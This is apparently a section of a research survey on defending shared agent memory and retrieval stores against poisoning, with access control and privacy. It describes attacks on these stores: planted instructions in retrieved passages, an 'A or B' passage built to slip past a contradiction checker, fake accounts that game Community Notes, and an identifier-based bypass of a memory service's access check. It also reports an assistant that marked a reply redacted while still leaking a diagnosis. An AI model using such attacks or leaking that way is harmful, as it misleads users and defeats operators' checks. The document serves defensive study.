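### Ten agents may count as three or four

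The method also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. In stores such as cq, agents confirm entries, and many agents run the same model or closely related ones. If five agents always made the same mistakes, their majority would be wrong as often as any one of them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

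$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors with each other, as do models with the same developer or architecture. So an operator can't make the raters independent just by choosing the best model from each company.

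If all five raters made one shared judgement 21% of the time and judged independently otherwise, which would give the correlation of 0.21, they would accept a false entry 8.8% of the time instead of 5.8%. Adding raters could never bring this below 4.2%, because the shared judgements would still be wrong a fifth of the time.

Some evidence is less discouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 when they checked other agents' work. The average overlap was low, at 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding, but this doesn't show that the models make mistakes independently. If overlap means shared mistakes as a fraction of all the mistakes made by either model, two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

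An operator can test its own judges for shared errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes giving a panel deliberately corrupted claims and checking whether the judges miss the same ones. If they do, the panel's agreement is no longer enough to accept a claim, and the system has to look for outside evidence.

The weight of an agent's confirmation also depends on what it confirms. If five agents apply a fix for Stripe on five different websites and the payments go through, each result is separate evidence, even if all five agents run the same model. The agents could still share a blind spot about what counts as success. A refund limit can't be tested this way, so five agents that call it plausible add little to one agent's opinion.

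### Community Notes looks for agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach short corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A simple majority vote would favour whichever political side had more raters, so X uses a "bridging" method, which selects notes supported by people who usually disagree.

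Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model at the centre of this method, which predicts the rating that user $u$ will give to note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating level, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates, and $i_n$ is the note's own helpfulness score. The last term depends on viewpoint, where $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale. The algorithm, not a person, sets these positions by finding the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The scale usually turns out to be political.

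When a user and a note are on the same side, $f_u f_n$ is positive and the model already predicts a good rating, so praise from that side alone raises $i_n$ only a little. Viewpoint can't explain praise from both sides, so $i_n$ has to rise to account for it. X normally shows a note only if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose ten raters of average generosity have positions of either −0.5 or 0.5. With $\mu$ at 0.17, and penalties of 0.15 on the helpfulness score and 0.03 on the viewpoint, the scores would be:

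| Ratings | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from one side, all "helpful" | 0.35 | No |
| Five from each side, but only one side says "helpful" | 0.29 | No |
| Five from each side, all "helpful" | 0.72 | Yes |

The first note would stay below 0.40 no matter how many more supporters it gained at the same position. This makes bridging harder to cheat than a majority vote, which Karel could win just by adding accounts.

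### Published notes are fairly accurate but slow and few

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites early research in which users who checked facts together were about as accurate as professionals. But it also cites figures showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. In another study it cites, 74% of misleading posts for which an accurate note had been submitted never displayed one.

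Real ratings don't show which notes deserved publication, so Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm held back only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With 20,000 notes and a realistic number of ratings, it usually held back more than 40%, even though every rater was honest. The quality of the notes also varied more in the second test, but sparse ratings probably explain much of the difference. A shared store would have the same problem, since most of its entries would interest only a few users.

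The simulations also included raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. When about 20% of raters did this to notes on one side of the scale, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes on that side and treated the other side normally. If the honest raters were polarised or chose notes by viewpoint, as few as 5% of raters could suppress most of the targeted notes.

The algorithm has a filter that ignores raters whose judgements match the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. The filter worked while bad raters were rare. In a version of the test where bad raters marked down helpful notes of every kind, the filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of all raters, because by then they were influencing the outcomes it checked them against. A contributor's record in a shared store would have the same weakness if the store measured it against other contributors'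 votes.

### Faking agreement between opponents

An attacker can also get a bad note published. Selvam and colleagues describe how one party could create accounts that appear to disagree. Each account first rates ordinary notes as a person with a particular viewpoint would. In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes ended up spread across most of the scale. All the accounts then rate the attacker's note as helpful, and the algorithm treats their ratings as agreement between people with opposing views.

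In a test on real notes with scores below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten additional ratings to pass the threshold. X requires a verified phone number, so ten accounts would cost about $30 for a month of prepaid phone plans, plus 50 cents for the time spent voting.

That estimate covers only the central model. X also looks for accounts that vote together, checks whether a note depends on the most active raters, and requires helpful ratings from both sides. Because of this research, X now recalculates each score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and an attacker can't choose which accounts it asks. If X asked 1% of accounts, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts, costing about $3,000, to get ten votes. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes, so outside researchers should test how well these defences work together.

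### Would bridging work for a model's knowledge?

Selvam and colleagues mention similar systems at Meta, TikTok and Google, but all of them check facts for social media users or video viewers. It isn't clear whether anyone has applied bridging to a language model's knowledge store.

The method would need some changes for the shop, where the main division might be between Brussels and Lisbon instead of left and right. If staff in Brussels confirmed the 200-euro limit and staff in Lisbon rejected it, the algorithm would withhold a rule that is correct in Brussels. The viewpoint score could still show that the support came from one group, and the operator could then ask whether the rule was local. But a dozen employees would hardly produce enough ratings to estimate anyone's position.

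*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a shared memory for agents, takes a simpler approach to the same aim. It counts a user's approval of an entry for a particular purpose as an endorsement. After ten endorsements, other users' agents can use the entry without asking for approval. The operator can require the endorsers to come from several groups, such as different organisations, but the system doesn't infer users' viewpoints from their votes.

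One rejection stops the count and sends the entry to a panel of up to 31 later users. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and twelve rejections remove it. A false entry can therefore avoid the panel only if every honest endorser misses the problem. If each has a probability $q$ of noticing, and the attacker controls $f$ of the $N$ endorsements, the probability of this is at most

$$(1-q)^{N-f}$$

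With $q$ at 0.6, ten endorsements and two fake accounts, the limit is 0.07%. Allowing for the chance that the panel clears a false entry by mistake raises the limit to 0.9%. But the formula gives 16% with eight fake accounts and 100% with ten, so the guarantee depends on something else to limit the number of fake accounts. It also weakens when honest reviewers make the same mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system with communities of up to 90 agents solving telecom support problems. None of the 12 malicious entries they submitted became community-confirmed. This is encouraging, but with only 12 attempts, the same result would be possible even if one attack in five normally succeeded. All the agents in each community also came from one model family, so their reviews weren't independent.

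The filtering may have removed useful knowledge too. In the largest communities, all three models scored higher with an unfiltered store than with only the confirmed entries. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 88% with the unfiltered store and 80% with the confirmed entries. These tests didn't include poison, and the researchers didn't report whether the differences were statistically significant.

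### A good record can be preparation for an attack

Karel might also work honestly for months before he adds his false rule. In *SuperLocalMemory*, Bhardwaj (2026) tested a trust score against this kind of behaviour. The system runs on one person's computer, where several agents write to the same memory. It isn't a store for many users, but the same score could be applied to people.

The score is Bayesian, which means that it starts with an assumption and updates it as evidence arrives:

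$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

An agent's trust score is calculated from $\alpha$, which increases with good behaviour, and $\beta$, which increases with bad behaviour. An agent starts with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives a score of 0.667. If the score falls below 0.3, the system stops the agent from writing or deleting anything.

In the simulation, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began adding false content. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249 over the next 100 operations, so the system would eventually have blocked it, but Bhardwaj doesn't report when. If every bad operation counted equally, the score would have fallen below 0.3 after about 77 of them, far more than the one Karel needs.

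The paper also gives another formula, in which every agent starts with full trust and each new event matters less as the agent's history grows. The system would then block a new agent after about 27 entries flagged as bad, and an agent with 100 earlier events and a full trust score after about 53. This should keep honest contributors with long records from being blocked over a few mistakes, but it also protects an attacker who builds up a good record first.

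Either score can fall only if something identifies the bad entries. SuperLocalMemory checks for contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of writing. One plausible refund rule on a new subject would trigger none of these checks and might count as further good behaviour. The system also records the contributor's trust score with each entry, so Karel's false rule would carry the high score he had when he wrote it.

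It would be better to limit what a good record lets a contributor do. The shop could let anyone with a good record add coding tips directly but require a manager's approval for every rule about money. Karel's months of good work would then give him no advantage in adding money rules, which is where he wants to cheat.

### Newcomers and people who start again

A bad record doesn't deter a contributor who can easily get a new one. SuperLocalMemory's misbehaving agent ended with a trust score of 0.249, while a new agent starts with 0.667. If the misbehaving agent's operator could register it under another name, it would regain the right to write and start with the higher score.

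A store can give newcomers less trust than that, but newcomers sometimes notice things that nobody else has. If Ines had spotted the refund problem in her first week, and her entry had to wait until she had built up a record, Tom would have kept getting wrong answers.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes that an existing member should vouch for each newcomer. The member stakes some of their own reputation and loses it if the newcomer turns out to be a fake account or to be colluding with others. Members can vouch for only a few people a year. Newcomers then have a probation period with limited influence, during which they can't vouch for anyone. A new identity is always worth less than one with a damaged reputation. There are no entry fees because they would exclude researchers with little money. The system would still favour people who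 know a member, although newcomers could also qualify in other ways, such as through recognition of their work. cq's plan to let new contributors propose entries but not review them is a milder form of probation.

None of this can rule out fake accounts completely. As *Clear Human Web* (2026) recounts, the computer scientist John Douceur showed that they are always possible unless a central authority certifies identities. Such an authority could check government-issued numbers, for example, but it is hard to find an authority that users everywhere trust, and many people don't want to hand over such information.

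This is a serious obstacle for a public store. The shop's task is much easier because it knows its employees and can give each of them one account. Karel would have trouble creating three more accounts, but he could still persuade three colleagues to confirm his rule.

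## How can a model answer well when some entries are bad?

Suppose Karel does persuade three colleagues to confirm his rule, and the shop stores it. The assistant can still avoid passing it on to Tom if no single entry can decide the answer. Several defences work after the retriever returns its list and before Tom sees a reply. Most look for an answer that several entries support.

### RobustRAG answers from one passage at a time

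An ordinary retrieval system puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so a single bad passage can change how the model reads the others. It might even contain an instruction to ignore them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced RobustRAG to prevent this. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage. If the passage doesn't help, the model replies "I don't know".
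2. The system discards the "I don't know" replies and counts how many passages led to each answer.
3. The answer with the most votes wins.

A bad passage can affect only the reply the model bases on it, so it can change only one vote. Suppose Tom asks how long EU customers have to return something they bought online, and the retriever finds ten passages. Six lead to "14 days", three lead to "30 days" and one leads to "I don't know". If an attacker rewrites one of the six to support 30 days, the count becomes 5 to 4 and the answer is still 14 days, but if the attacker rewrites two, it becomes 4 to 5 and the answer changes to 30 days.

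In general, if the leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, the leader survives $t$ rewritten passages when

$$a - t > b + t, \quad\text{or}\quad a - b > 2t$$

The margin here is 3, so the answer stays the same if an attacker rewrites one passage, but not necessarily if they rewrite two. If the attacker adds a passage instead, the lowest-ranked passage drops off the list. The count is then 6 to 4 if the removed passage was the unhelpful one, and 5 to 4 if it supported 14 days.

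This guarantee holds whatever the bad passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But it protects the result of the count, which can be wrong. If most of the honest passages are out of date, RobustRAG will protect the outdated answer.

Counting answers is harder when the model writes freely, because "14 days" and "two weeks" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG collects the keywords from each reply and keeps those that appear in enough replies. The model then writes the final answer from these keywords without seeing any passage. Another version runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word.

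Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them bad. On multiple-choice questions about the news, Mistral-7B answered 81% correctly without an attack, and the researchers could guarantee a correct answer to 71% whatever the bad passage contained. When the model had to write short answers, using the keyword version, the figures were 71% and 38%. The 38% is a minimum that allows for attacks nobody has thought of, and accuracy was 72% under the two attacks they tried. The guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten passages were bad. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system.

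The models are old, but the counting argument would apply to any model. A shop would have more trouble with the guarantee's other requirement, a limit on the number of bad passages. The researchers chose that number, but a shop doesn't know how many of its retrieved entries are bad.

### ReliabilityRAG looks for passages that agree

RobustRAG's keywords lose much of what the passages contain. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers only to choose which passages to trust. A smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked passages. The main model reads those passages together and writes the final answer.

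In the returns example, the model would read all six passages that support 14 days. This helps with longer answers. When Llama 3.2-3B wrote short biographies, it scored 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG.

The table shows accuracy on news questions with ten passages. In the attack, the top-ranked passage contained only an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, repeated ten times. Passages with plain false statements produced similar patterns.

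| Method | Llama 3.2-3B, no attack | Llama 3.2-3B, attack | GPT-4o-mini, no attack | GPT-4o-mini, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 64% | 48% | 77% | 49% |
| AstuteRAG | 66% | 3% | 60% | 45% |
| InstructRAG | 66% | 7% | 68% | 56% |
| RobustRAG | 65% | 61% | 71% | 68% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 66% | 76% | 70% |

ReliabilityRAG lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by one percentage point when there was no attack, and it improved Llama's. With Mistral-7B, it increased the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

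Shen and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it depends on another model to check passages for contradictions. They prove that bad passages will very probably stay out of the chosen group if they make up no more than a fifth of the list, the checker rarely errs and the list is long enough. Their checker was right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% of the time on a deliberately difficult one. The proof also assumes that a passage has the same effect alone as alongside others. An attacker could break this assumption with a passage that instructs the model to answer correctly when no other passages are present and wrongly otherwise.

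The researchers tested one attack designed to get past the checker. If the right answer is A and the attacker wants B, the bad passage tells the model to answer "A or B", which doesn't contradict A. They used a version of ReliabilityRAG for long lists, which repeatedly samples a few passages and favours those near the top. When the bad passage ranked first of 50, it got into the chosen group for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy fell no further than under the ordinary attack, because the model often answered A after reading the honest passages.

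Even the ordinary attack passed the filter more than half the time when it ranked first. Shen and colleagues designed the system for web search, where reaching the top is difficult because search companies have fought manipulation for decades. In the shop's store, rank depends mainly on how closely an entry matches the question, and Karel can write his entry to match. A defence that favours high-ranked entries could therefore favour his.

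### SMSR draws entries at random

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG were designed for collections that stay fixed while people use them. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) considers an agent's memory, which an attacker can keep adding to. The server signs each new entry with a secret key, and the system ignores entries without a valid signature. This reduced the success rate of attacks that inserted text directly into the database from 93–100% to zero. Signing doesn't stop Karel, because he is an ordinary user and the server signs his entries too.

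Against attackers like Karel, SMSR limits how often a bad entry can reach the model. The system retrieves 20 entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judge, also a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

A single bad entry has a 25% chance of being among the five in any draw. To give the malicious label a majority, it has to appear in at least three of the five draws:

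$$\binom{5}{3}0.25^3\,0.75^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.25^4\,0.75 + 0.25^5 \approx 0.104$$

The attack therefore succeeds at most 10.4% of the time. Sharma measured 8.0% over 450 trials using 15 questions about an invented company's policies. But the limit rises to 40.2% with two bad entries among the 20 and to 68.4% with three, so Karel could defeat the defence by writing his rule in a few different ways. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 90% to 85%. Each question also needed ten model calls instead of one.

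The calculation allows for an attacker who knows how the system works, but Sharma didn't test entries written to fool the judge. A judge also probably couldn't tell a correct refund limit from a malicious one unless it already had the correct limit.

### SecureCollaRAG compares independent sources

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, a system for organisations such as hospitals that each keep their own documents. The system collects documents from every organisation and links those with similar content. A neural network gives each document a credibility score based on its links, its wording and its source's record. A language model checks borderline cases against common sense. The system then discards low-scoring documents and updates each source's record.

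When DeepSeek-V3 answered questions about medical notes using several sources and no defence, an attack based on PoisonedRAG caused wrong answers 78.8% of the time. SecureCollaRAG reduced this to 5.2%. The researchers also designed a stealthier attack that alters details in otherwise normal documents, varying the changes so that the bad documents don't resemble each other. With the defence in place, this attack caused wrong answers 5.7% of the time on medical notes and 27.1% on general questions. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a successful attack, so these figures probably include some ordinary mistakes.

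The stealthier attack shows what someone might do if they knew the defence looked for similar documents. But Wang and colleagues also used this attack to make the poisoned examples they trained the neural network on, so a new attack might do better.

Their guarantee assumes that fewer than half the sources are malicious and that the malicious ones don't coordinate. Karel and his three colleagues would violate the second condition by coordinating. The proof also assumes that the network can separate good documents from bad ones with high probability, which is most of what an operator would want proved. The main results don't include how accurately the system answers when nobody is attacking it. On medical notes, it misjudged at most 7% of the good documents and at most 7% of the bad ones.

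### Labelling each entry and letting the model judge

The shop could instead give the model every retrieved entry, label each with its source, and let the model decide which to rely on. The labels might show that one rule came from Ines in Brussels last March and another came yesterday from a temporary worker. This approach doesn't require several entries on the same subject. It could also help Rui, since the label would show that Ines's rule came from a different shop.

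The system would have to produce the labels from its own records; otherwise Karel could write "from head office" in his entry. SMSR's signatures would help because they cover the text, the session and the time, so nobody without the key could alter these unnoticed. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes checking the origin of documents in government systems that answer questions about taxes and benefits.

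The evidence on how well models judge retrieved text is discouraging. AstuteRAG is designed to handle conflicts between retrieved text and the model's own knowledge, and InstructRAG has the model explain which passages are useful. Neither was designed to resist attackers, and in Shen and colleagues' tests, Llama's accuracy collapsed with both. GPT-4o-mini did better but still lost 15 points with AstuteRAG and 12 with InstructRAG.

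A model can also detect contradictions in retrieved text and still follow the poisoned claim, according to *Cordon-MAS* (2026). The paper's solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the final answer. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Mu, 2026) found that models in a medical test often gave in to wrong information that sounded authoritative.

These studies don't measure what a source label adds. In the closest experiments, described earlier, an agent trusted a claim just as much when it began with "a user states", and ShareMem's agents applied other people's preferences despite the labels. Newer models may use labels better, but a label alone seems unlikely to stop Karel.

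Relying on the model's own knowledge works worst for facts the model doesn't know, which are the ones the shop most needs its store for. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *PRA-RAG* that existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the retrieved content. Sharma tested a defence modelled on A-MemGuard, in which the model answered once with the memory and once without it, and used the answer without it if the two disagreed. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time, less often than with SMSR. Sharma attributes this to the model knowing nothing about the invented company, so the poisoned answer always looked inconsistent with its own. The defence would presumably have rejected a true policy for the same reason, so Tom would never have heard about Ines's rule.

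### Agreement is missing where knowledge is rare

Xiang and colleagues point out that a system can't answer reliably from retrieved text alone unless the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones. This condition is reasonable for a question about EU law, which thousands of websites cover. But Ines may be the only person who has told the assistant about the shop's refund limit, and the store is valuable largely because of entries like hers.

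The table shows what each method would do with her rule, based on the published settings. It assumes that nothing else in the store is about refunds, that the model answers only from the entries it sees, and that SMSR draws from 20 entries.

| Entries about the refund limit | RobustRAG with keywords | ReliabilityRAG | SMSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ines's (200 euros) | 200 euros | 200 euros | Usually no answer |
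| Only Karel's (2,000 euros) | 2,000 euros | 2,000 euros | Usually no answer |
| Both | The model sees both limits | Whichever ranks higher | Usually no answer |

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG discard "I don't know" replies, so when only one entry is relevant, it determines the answer. This preserves knowledge found in a single entry but gives no protection if that entry is false.

SMSR samples entries at random, so Ines's rule and Karel's each have the same 10.4% chance of appearing in most of the draws. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time in Sharma's tests, but the other 92% of answers were not necessarily right, because the tests counted "I don't know" as a successful defence. Accuracy without an attack was still 85%, so most of those questions probably didn't depend on a single entry.

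Mu found a similar problem in systems where several organisations keep their own documents and a server chooses which organisations to consult. Standard methods for excluding suspicious participants look for outliers. They often penalised honest specialists, whose knowledge differs from everyone else's, and let forged profiles through. Mu proposes judging participants by the quality of what they return, but that requires a way to tell whether an answer was good.

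Matching entries are strong evidence if several people wrote them independently, but they are a warning sign if one person wrote them all. RAGuard, which Cheng describes in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation Against Poisoning Attacks*, treats very similar texts as suspicious because an attacker may add several versions of the same claim.

The shop could reduce this problem by counting contributors instead of entries. RobustRAG can give a group of passages a single vote, so the shop could put each person's entries in one group. Karel would then have one vote however many entries he wrote, as long as he had only one account, but Ines's rule would still have only one supporter. The store would also need to record who agreed. If it merges duplicates, as ShareMem does, six people's entries may become one, and the store loses the record of their agreement unless the merged entry lists all six.

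### Using an entry that nobody has confirmed

Excluding every unconfirmed entry would leave gaps in the store, as strict admission did in ShareMem. The shop could instead use unconfirmed entries but treat them differently from confirmed ones.

The assistant could show Tom its source by telling him that the 2,000-euro limit comes from a single entry, which Karel added yesterday and nobody has confirmed. Tom knows Karel and might find this odd. He would learn much less from a stranger's name in a public store, and a warning has no effect if an agent issues the refund and nobody reads the warning.

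When entries disagree, the assistant could show both answers or ask a question. Shen and colleagues suggest this as future work for cases with no consistent majority. If the assistant asked Rui which shop he was in, it could apply the right limit without deciding that either entry was false. This wouldn't help if Karel's entry were the only one, because there would be no disagreement to notice.

The assistant could also ask a manager to confirm an entry the first time it would affect a refund. Managers would then review only the entries that somebody needed. Only the first customer affected by each entry would have to wait.

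The need for confirmation depends on what a mistake would cost. If a correct entry saves $g$ and a false one loses $l$, using it is worthwhile on average when the probability $p$ that it is correct satisfies

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

Suppose a good coding tip saves ten minutes and a bad one wastes an hour. The tip is worth trying if it has more than an 86% chance of being right. Skipping a manager's approval might save two euros of staff time, while a fraudulent refund loses 260 euros, so the model would need to be more than 99.2% certain that Karel's rule is right. Most entries in a well-run store might meet that standard. But a dishonest employee is especially likely to write an entry that removes a check on money, so the average reliability of the store's entries is a poor guide to Karel's rule.

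Ines's rule also concerns money, but it adds a check. If it were false, staff would waste a few minutes of a manager's time. The shop could therefore apply rules that make the assistant more cautious without confirming them, and require confirmation for rules that make it less cautious. Somebody could still abuse this by inventing approval requirements that slow everyone down, but an invented requirement would be easier to notice than a missing check.

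A language model would probably have to decide which entries remove a check, and Karel could try to disguise his entry as a tip for serving customers faster. The shop can avoid relying on that decision for refunds by programming its till to require a manager's code above 200 euros, whatever the assistant tells Tom. This works only for rules that someone has already thought to program, and the assistant was letting large refunds through until Ines typed in her rule.

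## Who may read a contribution, and can it be withdrawn?

If only the assistants in the Brussels shop can read Karel's rule, it can't mislead anyone in Lisbon. Limiting who can read an entry therefore contains the harm before anyone notices a problem. Once someone does, the shop needs to remove the entry and everything other agents have built on it.

Even true entries need limits on who can read them. Suppose Ines tells the assistant that she can't work on Thursday morning because of a hospital appointment. Her colleagues need to know that she will be away, but the reason is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) recommends getting users' consent before sharing their experience through a shared memory, and letting them inspect and delete what the system learned from them.

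Du observes that systems with several agents usually either let every agent read everything or give each one a separate store. Sharing everything exposes Ines's appointment, while separate stores keep her refund rule from reaching Tom. Du calls access lists for text records a natural but unexplored solution, although a team at Accenture had already built something close to this.

### Collaborative Memory ties each entry to the access behind it

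*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a store with a private tier for each user and a shared tier. After each task, a model writes entries for both. For the shared tier, the model is instructed to keep generally useful knowledge and remove details about the user.

The system records permissions as two graphs, or networks of links. One links each user to the agents they may use, and the other links each agent to the resources it may read, such as a database. The operator can add or remove links at any time. The system also permanently records who contributed each entry, when it was created, which agents helped produce it and which resources they used.

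When agent $a$ works for user $u$ at time $t$, it can read entry $m$ only if

$$A(m) \subseteq A(u,t) \quad\text{and}\quad R(m) \subseteq R(a,t)$$

Here $A(m)$ and $R(m)$ are the agents and resources behind the entry, $A(u,t)$ is the set of agents the user may use now, and $R(a,t)$ is the set of resources the agent may read now. The symbol $\subseteq$ means that everything in the first set is also in the second.

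Suppose the shop has a service agent, which reads the till records, and a buying agent, which reads the till records and the supplier contracts. Tom normally uses only the service agent, but in March he covers for the buyer and can use both. On 1 April he loses access to the buying agent.

| Entry | Agents behind it | Resources behind it | Tom in March | Tom in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above 200 euros need a manager's approval | Service | None | Visible | Visible |
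| Customers return coffee machines more than anything else | Service | Till records | Visible | Visible |
| The supplier pays us back in full for broken coffee machines | Buying | Contracts | Visible | Hidden |
| Each returned coffee machine costs us 40 euros after the supplier pays | Service and buying | Till records and contracts | Visible | Hidden |

Tom can no longer read the last entry, even though he is still allowed to see the till records, because the rule applies to whole entries. Nobody has to find these entries by hand, and the buyer can still read them. If Tom covers for the buyer again, he will regain access to them.

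The rule can miss an entry that an agent wrote from other entries. Suppose the buying agent answers a question using the third entry, without opening the contracts, and saves its answer. If the system lists only the resources that the agent opened, the contracts won't appear in the new entry's record. If the shop later stops the buying agent from reading contracts, the third entry will disappear but the new one will stay. To prevent this, a new entry's record would have to include the agents and resources recorded for every entry used to write it. Rezazadeh and colleagues list no record field that links an entry to earlier ones.

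Their three experiments used GPT-4o and simulated users. In the first, five users asked questions about news articles. When half the questions were common to all users, sharing memories reduced database searches and similar calls by up to 61% compared with keeping them separate, with about the same accuracy. In the second, four users with different jobs and permissions asked 200 business questions, and sharing again reduced calls. Those questions had no agreed answers, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy.

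In the third experiment, the researchers gradually gave five users access to five science agents and then took it away. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they had permission for at the time. These results show that the permission checks worked on calls to agents and databases, but not whether the wording of a visible entry revealed something from a resource the user could no longer access.

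### Tests of access and forgetting in shared assistants

*GATEMEM* (2026) tests assistants that serve many people in a medical, office, educational or household setting. It contains 91 invented episodes, averaging about 223 turns and 13 people each. The people add facts, change who may know what and ask the assistant to forget things. At 2,218 checkpoints, someone asks a question. In about a third of these cases the assistant should answer fully, in a third the person asks for something they aren't allowed to know, and in a third the person tries to recover information that the assistant has been told to forget.

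The table shows results for GPT-5.4, averaged over the four settings. The overall score is $U(1-A)(1-F)$, where $U$ is the share of legitimate questions answered properly, $A$ is the failure rate on access and $F$ is the failure rate on forgetting.

| Method | Legitimate questions answered | Access failures | Forgetting failures | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 85% | 18% | 7% | 65 |
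| Ordinary retrieval | 56% | 22% | 15% | 37 |
| Retrieval with access policies | 44% | 14% | 10% | 34 |
| A-Mem | 57% | 23% | 17% | 37 |
| Mem0 | 33% | 16% | 11% | 24 |
| ReMem, better version | 41% | 21% | 16% | 27 |

Adding access policies to retrieval reduced the leaks, but it also hid useful evidence or made the model too cautious. This method scored higher overall than using the whole history only in the office setting, and the difference was small (57.0 against 56.5).

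Putting the whole history in the prompt worked best on average, but an episode has only about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), and a busy shop's knowledge store would soon be much longer. How well the method works also depends heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, failed 69% of the access questions in the office setting when it had the whole history.

Some replies leaked information even though they looked careful. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was about dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. The assistant using A-Mem marked its reply as redacted but still confirmed that the chart was about the infection.

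### Leaks between colleagues who mean no harm

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 265 workplace scenarios in which nobody tries to extract private information. Every fact in a scenario has two labels, one for whether the task requires it and one for who may know it. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting may need to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

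The researchers compared a single agent that served everyone to two designs in which each person had their own agent, restricted to that person's information. The table shows averages across the eight models, all of which ran without lasting memory and with strong instructions to protect privacy.

| Design | Inappropriate details passed on | Hidden details that reached the wrong person | Necessary facts gathered | Tasks done correctly |
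|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 37% | 100% by definition | 96% | 72% |
| One agent each, with a coordinator | 26% | 15% | 70% | 49% |
| One agent each, contacting each other directly | 19% | 16% | 57% | 53% |

Separate agents leaked less, partly because they shared less of everything. The violation rates are somewhat high because a detail counted as leaked if it leaked in any of three attempts. People who checked part of the benchmark disagreed with about a fifth of the labels for who may know a fact, so some of the leaks are debatable.

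Gupta and colleagues then added memory to the design in which agents contact each other directly, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model. Each agent had a private store and could also read and write a shared one. With memory, the agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, but the share of hidden details that reached the wrong person rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions. The agents sent fewer messages and leaked less in them, but they wrote private details into memory that other people's agents could read.

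The same model passed on only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 36% of private details attached to a fact it needed and 43% of details that looked relevant to a decision but shouldn't have affected it. This suggests splitting Ines's message into two entries before storing it, one shared (she is away on Thursday morning) and one private (the reason). Leaks fell substantially when the researchers supplied cleaned facts and marked the private details, but in a real store, a person or model would have to make that split correctly.

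### Access checks in the database and in the model

A database can check permissions before the retriever ranks anything, so forbidden entries never reach the model. The model can't reveal text it hasn't received, however someone words the question. If the model receives everything and has to decide what to disclose, it will sometimes decide wrongly. In *CI-Work*, another workplace benchmark, Fu, Qin and colleagues measured violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% for leading models.

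The database must make this check every time an agent reads an entry. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, their own commercial memory service, which divides a customer's agents into groups. An agent that wasn't allowed to read another group's entries could still open one if it had the entry's identifier. The software identified the agent but checked only that it belonged to the right customer. After a repair the next day, all 36 similar attempts failed.

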